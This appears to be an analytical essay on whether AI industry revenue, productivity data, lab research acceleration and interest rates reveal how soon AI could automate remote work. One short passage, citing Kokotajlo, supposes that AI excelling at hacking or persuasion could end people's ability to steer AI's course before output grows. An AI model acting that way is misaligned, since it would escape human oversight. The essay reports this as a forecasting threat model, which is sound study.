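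The index is an imperfect sample of remote work. It covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out software with no visible interface and projects that require talking to the client. A second human freelancer would not match all the originals either, so a human-level score would be below 100 percent. Brand and Burnham (2026) warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not imply full automation.

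However, the index contains a lot of visual and audio work, which is difficult for AI. AI does better on office work, with the best agent scoring 75.5 percent on multi-hour tasks from banking, corporate law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. These jobs account for much more of the world's wages than ring design or animation, so the 15.8 percent may understate how much remote work AI can do.

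But AI also fell short on ordinary tasks at a research organization. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks based on its own work, including graphic design and short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two met 65 percent of the scoring criteria on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A later round, which Hong (2026) describes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, included both of those newer models, but none of the six models tested met Epoch's standard for its employees. Epoch's staff know AI well and wanted to see what it could do, so reluctance to adopt it cannot explain these results.

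### How long is the lag?

If adoption lagged capability by two to two and a half years, today's revenue would be consistent with AI that could already do all remote work. Revenue that triples every year would grow from $200 billion to between $2 trillion and $3 trillion in that time. Revenue alone therefore cannot rule out AI that capable, but the tests can, because AI still fails at much of the work in them even with the obstacles to adoption removed.

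They also allow a rough estimate of how much ability slow adoption could be hiding. If AI could do 15.8 percent of all remote work, measured by wages, that work would be worth about $3.2 trillion a year. Sold at 10 to 15 percent of the wage, it would bring in $320 billion to $470 billion, or about twice what the industry earns. At recent growth rates, revenue would reach that level in five to nine months. If AI could do a third of remote work, revenue would take 13 to 18 months to catch up. The estimate is weak mainly because the index counts projects instead of wages and contains little of the programming that brings in much of AI's revenue.

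For work that needs no license and little reorganization, an adoption lag of one to three years fits this evidence, Amodei's account and how quickly firms adopted coding agents. Where firms have to rebuild their operations or wait for new laws, a better guide is the 12 to 15 years that factories took after electricity became cheap, and some regulated professions could take longer. AI can spread faster than electric motors did because most of the work requires no new buildings.

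A lag this long has different consequences for forecasts of what AI can do and forecasts of what it will have replaced. Suppose AI becomes able to do every remote job at a competitive cost in 2030, and firms take another 15 years to reorganize around it. A 2026 prediction that millions of people would still be doing such jobs in 2040 would be right, and so would a prediction of full automation by 2030, if that means AI being able to do the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports the first prediction and makes today's modest economic effects weaker evidence against the second.

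## Could the economic effects arrive abruptly?

Suppose an accountant spends 1,000 hours a year on the books of 100 clients. If AI takes over half of her work and does it almost instantly, she can serve 200 clients in the same time. At 90 percent she can serve 1,000, and at 99 percent 10,000. The work she has left consists of bottleneck tasks, which AI cannot yet do and which limit the output of the whole job. If AI makes a share s of a job's working time k times faster, the job speeds up by:

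speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program can run on several processors.

| Share of the work AI does | Accountant's hours per 100 clients | Speedup if AI is almost instant | Speedup if AI is 10 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 2x | 1.8x |
| 90% | 100 | 10x | 5.3x |
| 99% | 10 | 100x | 9.2x |
| 100% | 0 | no limit | 10x |

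If AI works almost instantly, raising the automated share of an accountant's tasks from 90 to 99 percent adds far more output than all the earlier progress. If AI is only ten times faster than the accountant, the gains level off, though a firm could avoid this by running many copies at once.

But her customers may not want that much bookkeeping. If she keeps the same 100 clients, AI first saves her 500 hours, then another 400, then another 90. The last tenth of the work is worth only a tenth of her pay. Automating the last tasks adds most of the value only if customers buy far more of the work once it gets cheaper. That seems more likely for scientific research than for tax returns. With phone apps, the recent surge in new releases did not lead people to use apps more.

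Partial automation can also be worth less than its share of the work. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed the O-ring model, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model, one badly done step lowers the value of all the others because the qualities of the steps multiply. If AI gets each step of a 20-step project right 95 percent of the time, the result is flawless in 36 percent of cases. At 99 percent per step, that rises to 82 percent. An employer who can't tell which results are flawless may prefer to hire a person, so a small gain in reliability could turn a nearly worthless product into a very valuable one. Until then, the people who do the remaining steps may become more valuable, because their mistakes would spoil more good work.

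Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, and several coauthors have applied similar reasoning to whole economies. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Christopher Tonetti call the tasks that hold back output weak links, and find that growth speeds up only slowly even as machines take over more tasks. The formula helps explain why. If programming makes up 2 percent of an economy's work and AI does all of it instantly, output rises by a factor of 1 ÷ 0.98, or about 2 percent. Weak links can therefore delay AI's effects, and they also limit those effects as long as people still have to do some of the work.

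### Would many jobs change at once?

National figures combine many occupations, and AI will probably become able to do them at different times. Imagine that all remote work consists of 100 occupations, each with $200 billion in yearly wages. AI companies earn nothing from an occupation until AI can do all of it, and 10 percent of its wages from then on. If AI becomes able to do ten more occupations each year, the companies' yearly revenue grows by $200 billion a year until it reaches $2 trillion, even though the revenue from each occupation arrives all at once. If 80 of the occupations instead depend on the same missing ability, gaining that ability adds $1.6 trillion in yearly revenue as soon as firms can adopt the AI and suppliers can provide the chips.

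An abrupt change in the total economic effect therefore requires bottlenecks that many jobs share. The best candidate is AI's inability to learn on the job, which Patel points to, since nearly every job involves some such learning. Unreliability on long projects is another candidate. It is hard to know in advance how much the bottlenecks overlap between jobs. The AI Futures Project faces a smaller version of this problem in its forecasting model, where it has to assume either that AI masters the hardest coding tasks nearly all at once or that a few remain out of reach for a long time.

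Even in a single job, there would be some warning if AI took over tasks at a steady pace. If AI took over a tenth of the accountant's work each year, she would be twice as productive after five years, five times as productive after eight and ten times as productive after nine. Productivity data suggest that AI was doing less than a tenth of remote work by mid-2026, a speedup of at most 1.1x. To do all of it within five years, AI would have to take over at least 18 percent of the work each year, several times its average pace since 2023.

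### ChatGPT and coding agents

AI revenue has jumped at least twice. Before ChatGPT, OpenAI's language models were a niche product. The company earned only about $28 million in 2022, including ChatGPT's first month, according to You and Bye. By the end of 2023, its annualized revenue was about $2 billion.

ChatGPT's launch was mainly a case of fast diffusion. OpenAI finished training the underlying model in early 2022, months before it released a version as a free chatbot. GPT-4, which followed in March 2023, was a much better model and probably explains part of the later growth. Still, anyone who judged language models by their revenue in October 2022 would have badly underestimated what people would soon pay for them.

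The surge in coding agents looks more like a threshold. You and Bye suggest that the agents became good enough around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. The combined revenue run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic then nearly doubled in three months, to about $55 billion. It doubled again in about four months, though You and Bye warn that the dates and figures are too rough to take literally.

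If a threshold caused the surge, use of AI should have risen much more sharply than its ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four capability measures, but attributed it to reasoning models, which began to appear in 2024. So AI was already improving quickly before Opus 4.5. The improvement in coding still surprised some forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, for example, had estimated that the length of coding tasks AI can finish doubles every 5.5 months, and in the spring he shortened that to 4 months.

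The two studies of programmers give mixed evidence, since one found that gains jumped when Opus 4.5 came out and the other found that gains grew with experience. Claude Code was already selling well before Opus 4.5 could have contributed much. Most plausibly, better models made a new kind of work possible, and customers then spread it through their firms over the following months.

The surge was abrupt for Anthropic but small relative to the world's remote wages. Its revenue run rate rose by about $21 billion in the first quarter of 2026, which is about a tenth of a percent of those wages. Crossing a threshold in a single field can therefore greatly increase a company's revenue with little effect on national output. If law, accounting and management shared a threshold, crossing it could affect output far more, and the coding surge suggests that revenue would begin to respond within months.

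### Could AI automate its own research first?

The economic effects could also arrive abruptly if AI companies automate their own research first. A developer can use a new model for research before selling it to customers. If AI automated that research, and the research then produced AI able to do every other remote job, there would be little economic impact between the two steps. Some forecasters expect this to end in a software-only singularity, runaway progress in which AI improves its own software without much more hardware.

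In his 2020 essay *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo was most concerned with the point after which people could no longer do much to influence how AI turns out. He argued that this point could pass before world output accelerates, because a few systems that excel at research, hacking or persuasion might be enough to bring it about, even if those skills had not yet brought in much revenue.

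Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued for the opposite order in *Takeoff speeds* (2018), predicting that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within a single year. World output now grows about 3 percent a year, and doubling in four years would require growth of 19 percent a year. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds extraordinarily capable AI, someone will build slightly worse AI, and many people will be trying to profit from it.

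The two disagree partly about how useful the slightly worse AI would be. Under the bottleneck formula, AI that does 90 percent of a job raises output per worker tenfold, and AI that does 99 percent raises it a hundredfold, which favors an abrupt change. But a tenfold gain would already be obvious, so the same formula supports Christiano if AI spends a few years at that stage and firms use it widely.

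Their forecasts also concern different events. The cost rule for productivity implies that full automation of remote work would raise US total factor productivity by about 24 percent, or less than 6 percent a year if spread over four years. Full automation of remote work could therefore arrive before output growth reached Christiano's 19 percent, and both forecasts could be right.

Kokotajlo's group uses revenue as one way to estimate when an Automated Coder will arrive, but gives more weight to uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up work. The group thinks it has a better idea of how much uplift an Automated Coder would provide than of how much revenue it would bring in.

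### Why Erdil doubts a software-only singularity

Erdil expects AI research to be about as hard to automate as other remote work, because a researcher deals with many messy details besides writing code and interpreting results. He also thinks progress depends on data and on computing power for experiments, which adding automated researchers would not by itself supply. Finally, he objects that software progress might slow down if the supply of chips stopped growing, because many efficiency improvements seem to work only in large training runs and to need a lot of computing to discover.

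By the bottleneck formula, if waiting for experiments takes up a fifth of a project's time, infinitely fast researchers can make the project only five times faster. For a tenfold speedup, experiments can't take up more than a tenth of the original time. Better researchers could reduce the waiting by choosing more informative experiments. According to the AI Futures Project, preliminary results from P-Zero Research put Claude Opus 5 level with human experts at such judgments, on tasks where researchers can check the answer.

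*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) offers some support for Erdil's point about data. Patel and Han trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. Researchers who only invented better designs would miss most of the combined gain. But AI can also write, select and clean data, so the result supports Erdil's point mainly if the next improvements require data from the outside world.

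Erdil called his arguments "not very strong." He gave a 10 percent chance that algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months within the next decade while the world's stock of AI chips no more than doubled. He thought a software-only singularity was about as likely as not if his objections failed. These figures imply that he gave the objections roughly an 80 percent chance of holding.

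### How much does AI speed up the labs?

Anthropic's staff surveys suggest that uplift grew very quickly. In September 2025, the median respondent reported that AI made them 1.25 times as fast. In April 2026, the average was 4 times. The AI Futures Project extrapolates uplift minus one, which is zero when AI doesn't help. That figure rose from 0.25 to 3 between the two surveys, a twelvefold increase in seven months.

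The two surveys are hard to compare because the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest Claude Code users, while the later one is a geometric mean. The April survey was also about Mythos Preview, an unusually large jump from earlier models. Adjusting for that jump lengthens the doubling time of uplift minus one from about two months to 3.5 months.

Staff probably overestimate their gains, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. METR (2026) criticized another Anthropic survey for its sample size and question framing, and thought its results were weak evidence about the overall level of risk. In a later review of the evidence, METR (2026) cited self-reported gains of about 4x and 2x, and noted the cautions in both original reports. A constant exaggeration would inflate the estimate of current uplift without much affecting the estimated growth rate. If staff came to expect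 more as the models improved, the estimated growth rate would be wrong as well.

Kokotajlo's median estimate is more conservative than the surveys, with uplift of 2x and uplift minus one doubling every five months. He puts the Automated Coder at an uplift of 20x. The next table shows how long uplift would take to reach 20x from different starting points.

| Uplift at the start | Doublings of uplift minus one | Time at five months per doubling |
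|---|---|---|
| 4x | 2.7 | 13 months |
| 2x | 4.2 | 21 months |
| 1.2x | 6.6 | 33 months |
| 1.04x | 8.9 | 44 months |

The last two rows start from the upper and lower results of METR's second trial with developers. Even the lowest starting point delays the milestone by only about two years compared with Kokotajlo's estimate. The assumption that growth stays exponential matters much more, and bottleneck tasks are a good reason to doubt it. Under the formula, a 20x speedup means AI has taken over 95 percent of the work. A reader of the forecast objected that no speedup, however large, would show that AI could manage without programmers, since the remaining 5 percent might be indispensable.

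Faster coding is also different from faster research. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code, and Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what that implies about Anthropic's researchers. If they used to spend half their time on things other than coding, and every useful piece of code still needs as much of that other work, their output of useful code could at most double. An eightfold rise would mean either that coding had taken up at least seven eighths of their time or that much of the new code adds little to the research.

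METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Kwa also wrote, estimates that AI could do 25 to 50 percent of AI research work in January 2026. That corresponds to uplift of 1.33x to 2x. Research also needs computing power, so the model combines the two:

research output = (human labor ÷ share not automated)^α × computing power^ζ

Kwa's guesses imply an α between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling effective labor raises research output by only 7 to 27 percent. The median forecast is still that AI will automate 99 percent of AI research around 2032, because both automation and computing power keep growing.

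### Is Anthropic's research really accelerating?

The METR study that helped change Patel's mind measured the acceleration more directly and found that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively estimates that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

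That is hard to reconcile with Kwa's guesses. For AI alone to make research 1.8 times as fast only by multiplying labor, the uplift would have to be more than 5x, even at the value of α most favorable to labor. Either computing power limits research less than Kwa assumed, or AI also helps researchers get more out of each experiment, or METR credits AI with too much of the acceleration.

The estimate of the acceleration is uncertain. It ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd finds a similar disagreement between Anthropic's own capability index and Epoch AI's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics drives more of the progress on Epoch's. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of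 AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

The doubling in the speed of Anthropic's progress in late 2025 may also have a simpler explanation than automated research. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of LessWrong comments by a pseudonymous writer, points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Coding agents were then too weak to have caused that speedup. Perhaps Anthropic got the same one-time benefit from reasoning training a year later. If so, its pace should stay near the new level, whereas a feedback loop from automated research should keep raising it.

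Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that a single jump with Mythos and otherwise unchanged progress could explain the publicly released models. Internal models make the acceleration much clearer. The result also exceeded Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a 1.15x to 1.3x speedup for the year. METR (2026), in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, considered it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

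A twofold speedup is far short of Erdil's tenfold one. But it counts against his expectation that AI research would be about as hard to automate as other remote work, since no study has found a comparable effect across other office jobs. His objections about computing power and data remain open, because a company whose chip supply is growing quickly has not yet had to make progress without additional chips.

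### What does falling pretraining loss add?

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, another measure of progress inside the labs. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before it is trained to act as an assistant. It is the logarithm of perplexity, which is three for a model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one third.

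In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed for METR the loss of 13 models on code that OpenAI had kept out of their training. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by 0.156 a year, about seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell about 2 percent a year in the first period and about 14 percent a year in the second.

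The timing of the sudden drop in loss fits AI having begun to speed up research, but it also fits the release of a backlog of human research and unused computing power. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it completed a model that its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition. Ordinary human research and the delayed use of larger computers could then explain the drop. If they do, the loss should soon fall more slowly again.

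The measurements also have problems. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the philosopher Toby Ord is concerned the curve's shape might be an artifact. The loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not cover reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

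GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar pretraining losses, although they were released almost three years apart. During 2024 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew about fourteenfold. OpenAI therefore became far better at making useful products while its pretraining hardly improved. A base model could also improve rapidly but bring in little new revenue until its developer has trained it further, tested it and put it on sale.

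### Models that companies do not sell

Revenue can also trail capability because companies hold models back. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at the two companies. They said that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. Some want to keep future models for internal use only. An unreleased research version of Claude has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, but Anthropic has no sales from that model.

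OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, while Anthropic responded that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. In an earlier case, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over potentially critical cybersecurity risks.

A lab may leave a model unreleased because it trained the model for its own use. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an internal model that Anthropic used heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. Anthropic had no plan to release it and said it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. The model was noticeably better than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

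Anthropic's own charts show a larger recent gap. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, on the company's combined measure of capability.

The AI Futures Project's data allow a rough estimate of how much revenue this could hide. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for each year's worth of progress in capability. If the best internal models are three months ahead of the public ones, selling them might eventually raise revenue by a factor of about 1.8:

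10^0.25 ≈ 1.8

For the industry, that would mean about $350 billion instead of nearly $200 billion, still far below the $2 trillion to $3 trillion that full automation of remote work should bring in at low prices. Axios also reports that the internal models do not yet surpass people in virtually every field. So withheld models are not enough to explain today's low revenue. But if companies withheld their best models for a full year, the same calculation would give a factor of ten, and revenue would be a poor guide to what the models could do.

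### What can revenue still reveal?

The likelihood ratio for today's low revenue depends on whether, on the near view, the effects of full automation arrive gradually or abruptly. Suppose revenue this low has a probability of 0.9 on the far view, and 0.3 if full automation is less than five years away and its effects arrive gradually. If the effects arrive abruptly, low revenue is as likely as on the far view.

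| Chance of abrupt effects, if the near view is right | Probability of low revenue on the near view | Likelihood ratio for the far view |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.42 | 2.1 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 0.78 | 1.2 |

These numbers are illustrative, but they show why people can agree on the revenue figures and draw different conclusions from them. Someone who already expected abrupt effects learns almost nothing from low revenue, while someone who expected both short timelines and gradual effects should become less confident in one or the other.

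If AI overcomes the bottlenecks in different jobs at different times, revenue remains a useful guide throughout. It should spread from programming to other fields as AI becomes able to do the work, and a long period without new fields would be evidence that full automation is far off. If automating many jobs depends on one ability that AI lacks, low revenue is no guide to how soon AI will gain it. Revenue would still rise soon after AI gained that ability, provided that companies sold the AI and had enough chips to run it.

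Revenue is least informative about a software-only singularity, because the crucial work happens inside a few companies and nobody pays them for it. If Erdil is right that research needs much more computing power, revenue becomes more informative, because the companies have to pay for the chips. You and Bye describe a loop in which better AI brings in more revenue, which pays for the computing power to make AI better still. If sales stagnated for a long time, investors would be less willing to fund the next round of chips, which could slow the research.

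## Which indicators could tell the views apart?

An economic indicator can help settle this dispute only if people with different views expect different values for it. It should also move early and have few causes other than AI, and statisticians should be able to measure it well. The US labor share easily meets the first condition, because full automation of remote work would lower it by about 24 percentage points. But it would fall late, and it has been drifting down for other reasons since around 2000.

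People who disagree about full automation also disagree about why AI's economic effects are still modest. Four explanations lead to different expectations for the next few years:

- Missing abilities: AI lacks abilities that most jobs need, and developers will take decades to supply them. Erdil's position is close to this.
- Slow adoption: AI can do nearly all remote work already, or soon will, but firms will take many years to hand the work over.
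- Near threshold: many jobs depend on the same few missing abilities, and AI will gain them within about five years.
- Research first: AI will automate AI research within a few years and change little else until it has. Patel has held something like this since November 2026.

Somebody could also combine them, for instance by expecting automated research to supply the abilities that other jobs are waiting for.

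### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

The best-known attempt to look for such signs in national statistics is *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* by the economist William Nordhaus (2015; journal version 2021). Nordhaus derived seven tests from simple models and applied them to US data. He defined a singularity as a point after which computing and AI make growth accelerate sharply, and set the threshold at growth of 20 percent a year.

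In his main model, firms produce output with labor and information capital, such as computers and software:

output growth = capital share × (improvement in capital + growth in capital) + labor share × growth in labor

Whether better computers lead to explosive growth depends on how easily information capital can replace labor. If the elasticity of substitution is below one, labor becomes the bottleneck, and better computers eventually make little difference. If it is above one, firms keep shifting toward computers as they improve, and capital's share of income approaches 100 percent. Computers then produce more computers, and growth rises without limit. In Nordhaus's simulation of an economy with a constant workforce, capital that improves 10 percent a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth became explosive after about 70 years.

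| Expected on the way to a singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on goods that quickly get cheaper | The share shrank slightly | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | TFP growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted down | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
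| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages, at an increasing pace | They fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew slightly more slowly | Negative |
| Information capital makes up a growing share of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wage growth accelerates | It slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% | Negative |

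Even the two positive results suggest the singularity is far away. In the simulation, growth passes 20 percent a year when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If the capital share keeps rising at its pace since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant. Repeating the first calculation today gives a similar date. Nonlabor income is now 47.3 percent of nonfarm business output, and at an increase of 0.47 percentage points a year, it would reach 80 percent in the mid-2090s.

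These dates assume that the trends stay linear, so the method could not have predicted a threshold. Nordhaus's model also leaves out AI that improves itself. As Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model* notes, growth in the model accelerates even though the rate of innovation never changes. His results are therefore evidence against a gradual takeover by information capital that was already under way by 2014, but they are little evidence about whether AI will automate research first.

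Phil Trammell later updated and extended the tests and found the variables "just as flat" as before, as he explained in Trammell and Ho's conversation. He now works on a regularly updated version. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* rated 12 indicators on July 1, 2026:

| Rating | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong evidence of transformation | Capital share; software and research as a share of business capital |
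| Mild evidence | Real interest rates; electricity generation; information equipment as a share of all equipment; software relative to research |
| Neutral | Output growth; TFP; labor productivity; energy use; two measures of capital's share along supply chains |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present." Its ratings compare each indicator with a range of simulated outcomes in which the old trend stopped in 2010. A value above 80 percent of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95 percent as strong. An indicator can therefore get a strong rating just by continuing to rise as it did before 2010, and both of the strong ones did so. By chance alone, two or three of the 12 indicators would be expected to rate as mild or strong. Six did, but several of them measure the same shift toward software and computers.

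Trammell accepts that many such measures respond late, and compares relying on them to forecasting the weather by looking out of the window. For a while, GDP may not even reflect changes already under way. Once a good is cheap and abundant, as food became long ago, people spend little of their income on it, so further increases in its production hardly affect measured growth. If AI made one product after another abundant, spending would move to whatever was still scarce, and real GDP might grow only modestly while daily life changed a great deal.

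He has more hope for the network-adjusted capital share, which could move earlier. It measures the fraction of a product's price that ends up with owners of capital, counting payments all the way down the supply chain. A café might spend $1 of a $5 coffee on its staff, keep $1 as profit and pay $3 to suppliers, who in turn pay their own workers, owners and suppliers. If the share reached 100 percent for computer chips, machines could keep making them without any human labor. For semiconductors it has stayed around 50 percent, but the detailed figures come out only every five years. In the broader electronics sector, which the Stanford tracker covers, the share is flat or falling slightly.

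### Newman's list

Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, chose signs that the public could observe sooner. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* (Newman, 2025) describes the slowest and fastest paths he could defend to AI that can cost-effectively replace people in more than 95 percent of economic activity. On the slow path, AI has not drastically changed the world by 2035. On the fast path, AI might pass the 95 percent threshold after 2028, or sooner with several lucky breakthroughs. If AI followed the fast path, Newman expected major progress on many of his indicators in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

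Some of the signs have appeared. Reasoning models have kept improving in mathematics, programmers now give agents much longer tasks, and spending on data centers is still growing fast. Newman also looked for a larger model with broad gains, preferably before the end of 2025. OpenAI made its big advance in pretraining a few months after that.

Other signs are missing or weak. One of Newman's indicators is AI doing well on work without clear right answers, such as drafting a marketing campaign from a company's scattered files. Another is adoption spreading beyond enthusiasts because AI can adapt to a workplace as a new hire does. Outside programming, most firms still spend little on AI, and Patel still finds that models cannot learn a job. The record for 2026 is better than Newman's slow path but well short of nearly all his indicators.

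Newman sensibly argues that slow adoption doesn't necessarily mean AI is progressing slowly if the cause is regulation or entrenched interests, provided these don't also hold up AI development. But if firms fail to adopt AI out of mere inertia, that suggests AI is not yet flexible enough to fit into their existing ways of working.

He considered AI's effect on AI research the most important question, and doubted that outsiders would see it. METR's work inside Anthropic has since given them a partial view. METR found a doubling in speed, but this does not settle which path AI is on, because Newman's slow path also has AI doubling the speed of research. Reaching that level by 2026 is early for a path that runs to 2035, but a further doubling would be much more informative.

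### Interest rates as a forecast

Financial markets might reveal the approach of full automation before any of these statistics. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued at the start of 2023 that investors who expected transformative AI soon would push up real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. Their argument rests on a standard equation:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the expected growth of consumption, and θ measures how strongly people prefer to keep their consumption steady over time. Somebody who expects to be rich in ten years has little reason to save now and good reason to borrow. If everybody expects this, lenders can charge more interest. With ρ at 1 percent and θ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

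Fear of extinction has the same effect, by raising ρ. Suppose people think there is a 50 percent chance that humanity will die out next year. Somebody who borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5 on average. Everyone will want to borrow until the interest rate reaches 100 percent.

Chow and colleagues put AI forecasts into a version of this model. In their version, growth is 1.8 percent a year until transformative AI arrives. After that, there is a 15 percent chance of extinction and an 85 percent chance of 30 percent growth.

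| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in the 30-year real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The actual 30-year rate in the US was 1.6 percent at the end of 2022, and real rates in their data had never passed 5 percent. They concluded that investors were decisively rejecting the prospect of transformative AI within ten years. If investors were wrong, anyone who bet on higher rates could make a fortune. A rise of three percentage points would cut the value of US government bonds by roughly $2 trillion, which gives traders a strong reason to forecast correctly. The three developed the argument further in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

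The argument is much weaker for full automation of remote work than for 30 percent growth. By the cost rule for productivity, automating all remote work would raise output by about 24 percent, leaving aside any extra investment it sets off. Spread over ten years, that is 2.2 points of growth a year. With θ at 1, the ten-year real rate would rise by 2.2 points if investors were certain this would happen, and by about one point if they gave it a 50 percent chance. The 30-year rate would rise by only about 0.7 points in the first case and 0.4 points in the second.

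Ordinary events can move rates that much. The 30-year real rate rose two points during 2022, and Chow and colleagues thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more likely causes than AI. By July 2026, the ten-year real rate was elevated but not clearly outside its historical range, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. This suggests that investors do not widely expect imminent explosive growth, though they could still think full automation of remote work is quite likely within a decade.

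### Could good news about AI lower interest rates?

Economists have also questioned whether interest rates would rise. One objection is that the people who set the price of safe bonds may not be the ones who get rich. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which growth rises from 2 to 11 percent a year, while the safe interest rate falls to near zero and the extra return investors demand for holding stocks rises from 6 to more than 20 percent.

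Chow and colleagues had anticipated part of this and argued that interest rates roughly reflect the wishes of investors weighted by wealth. Even if only a small elite expected to become very rich, its desire to spend more now would push rates up. The disagreement is over who holds the bonds. An owner of AI companies may stop saving because he expects to be richer, but a lawyer who fears losing her job to AI may save more and want safe assets.

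Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raises a different problem, that economic growth "is not really one thing." If growth meant only more of today's goods, an extra dollar would be worth much less to people once they were rich. But if AI brought a treatment that reversed aging, they might want to save every dollar they could to pay for it.

High AI stock prices can't easily substitute for interest rates either. They could reflect confidence in the companies' profits, but workers might also buy AI stocks as insurance against losing their incomes to AI. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote except for the preface, presents a model of this kind. Chow and colleagues add that successful AI could lower stock prices by raising interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

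### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) compares US government bond yields before and after 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They had often begun to fall before the release, perhaps because outside experts already had access to the model.

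Andrews and Farboodi used the forecasting website Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. They counted a release as good news if the median date the site's users forecast for general AI moved earlier around that release. Yields fell clearly only around these releases. The pattern did not depend on any three of the dates, and most of it remained after they accounted for economic surprises and other news.

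Taken at face value in the interest-rate equation, the result is bad news for growth. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 points a year, or else lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or an end to scarcity by 0.098 points. They also discuss several explanations in which investors expect AI to raise growth:

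- AI shifts wealth toward people who own risky assets, and the people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less.
- The gains go to wealthy households that save much of their income, which increases the demand for safe assets.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances, so its bonds become safer. Howard Kung and James Paron are among the economists who propose this, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

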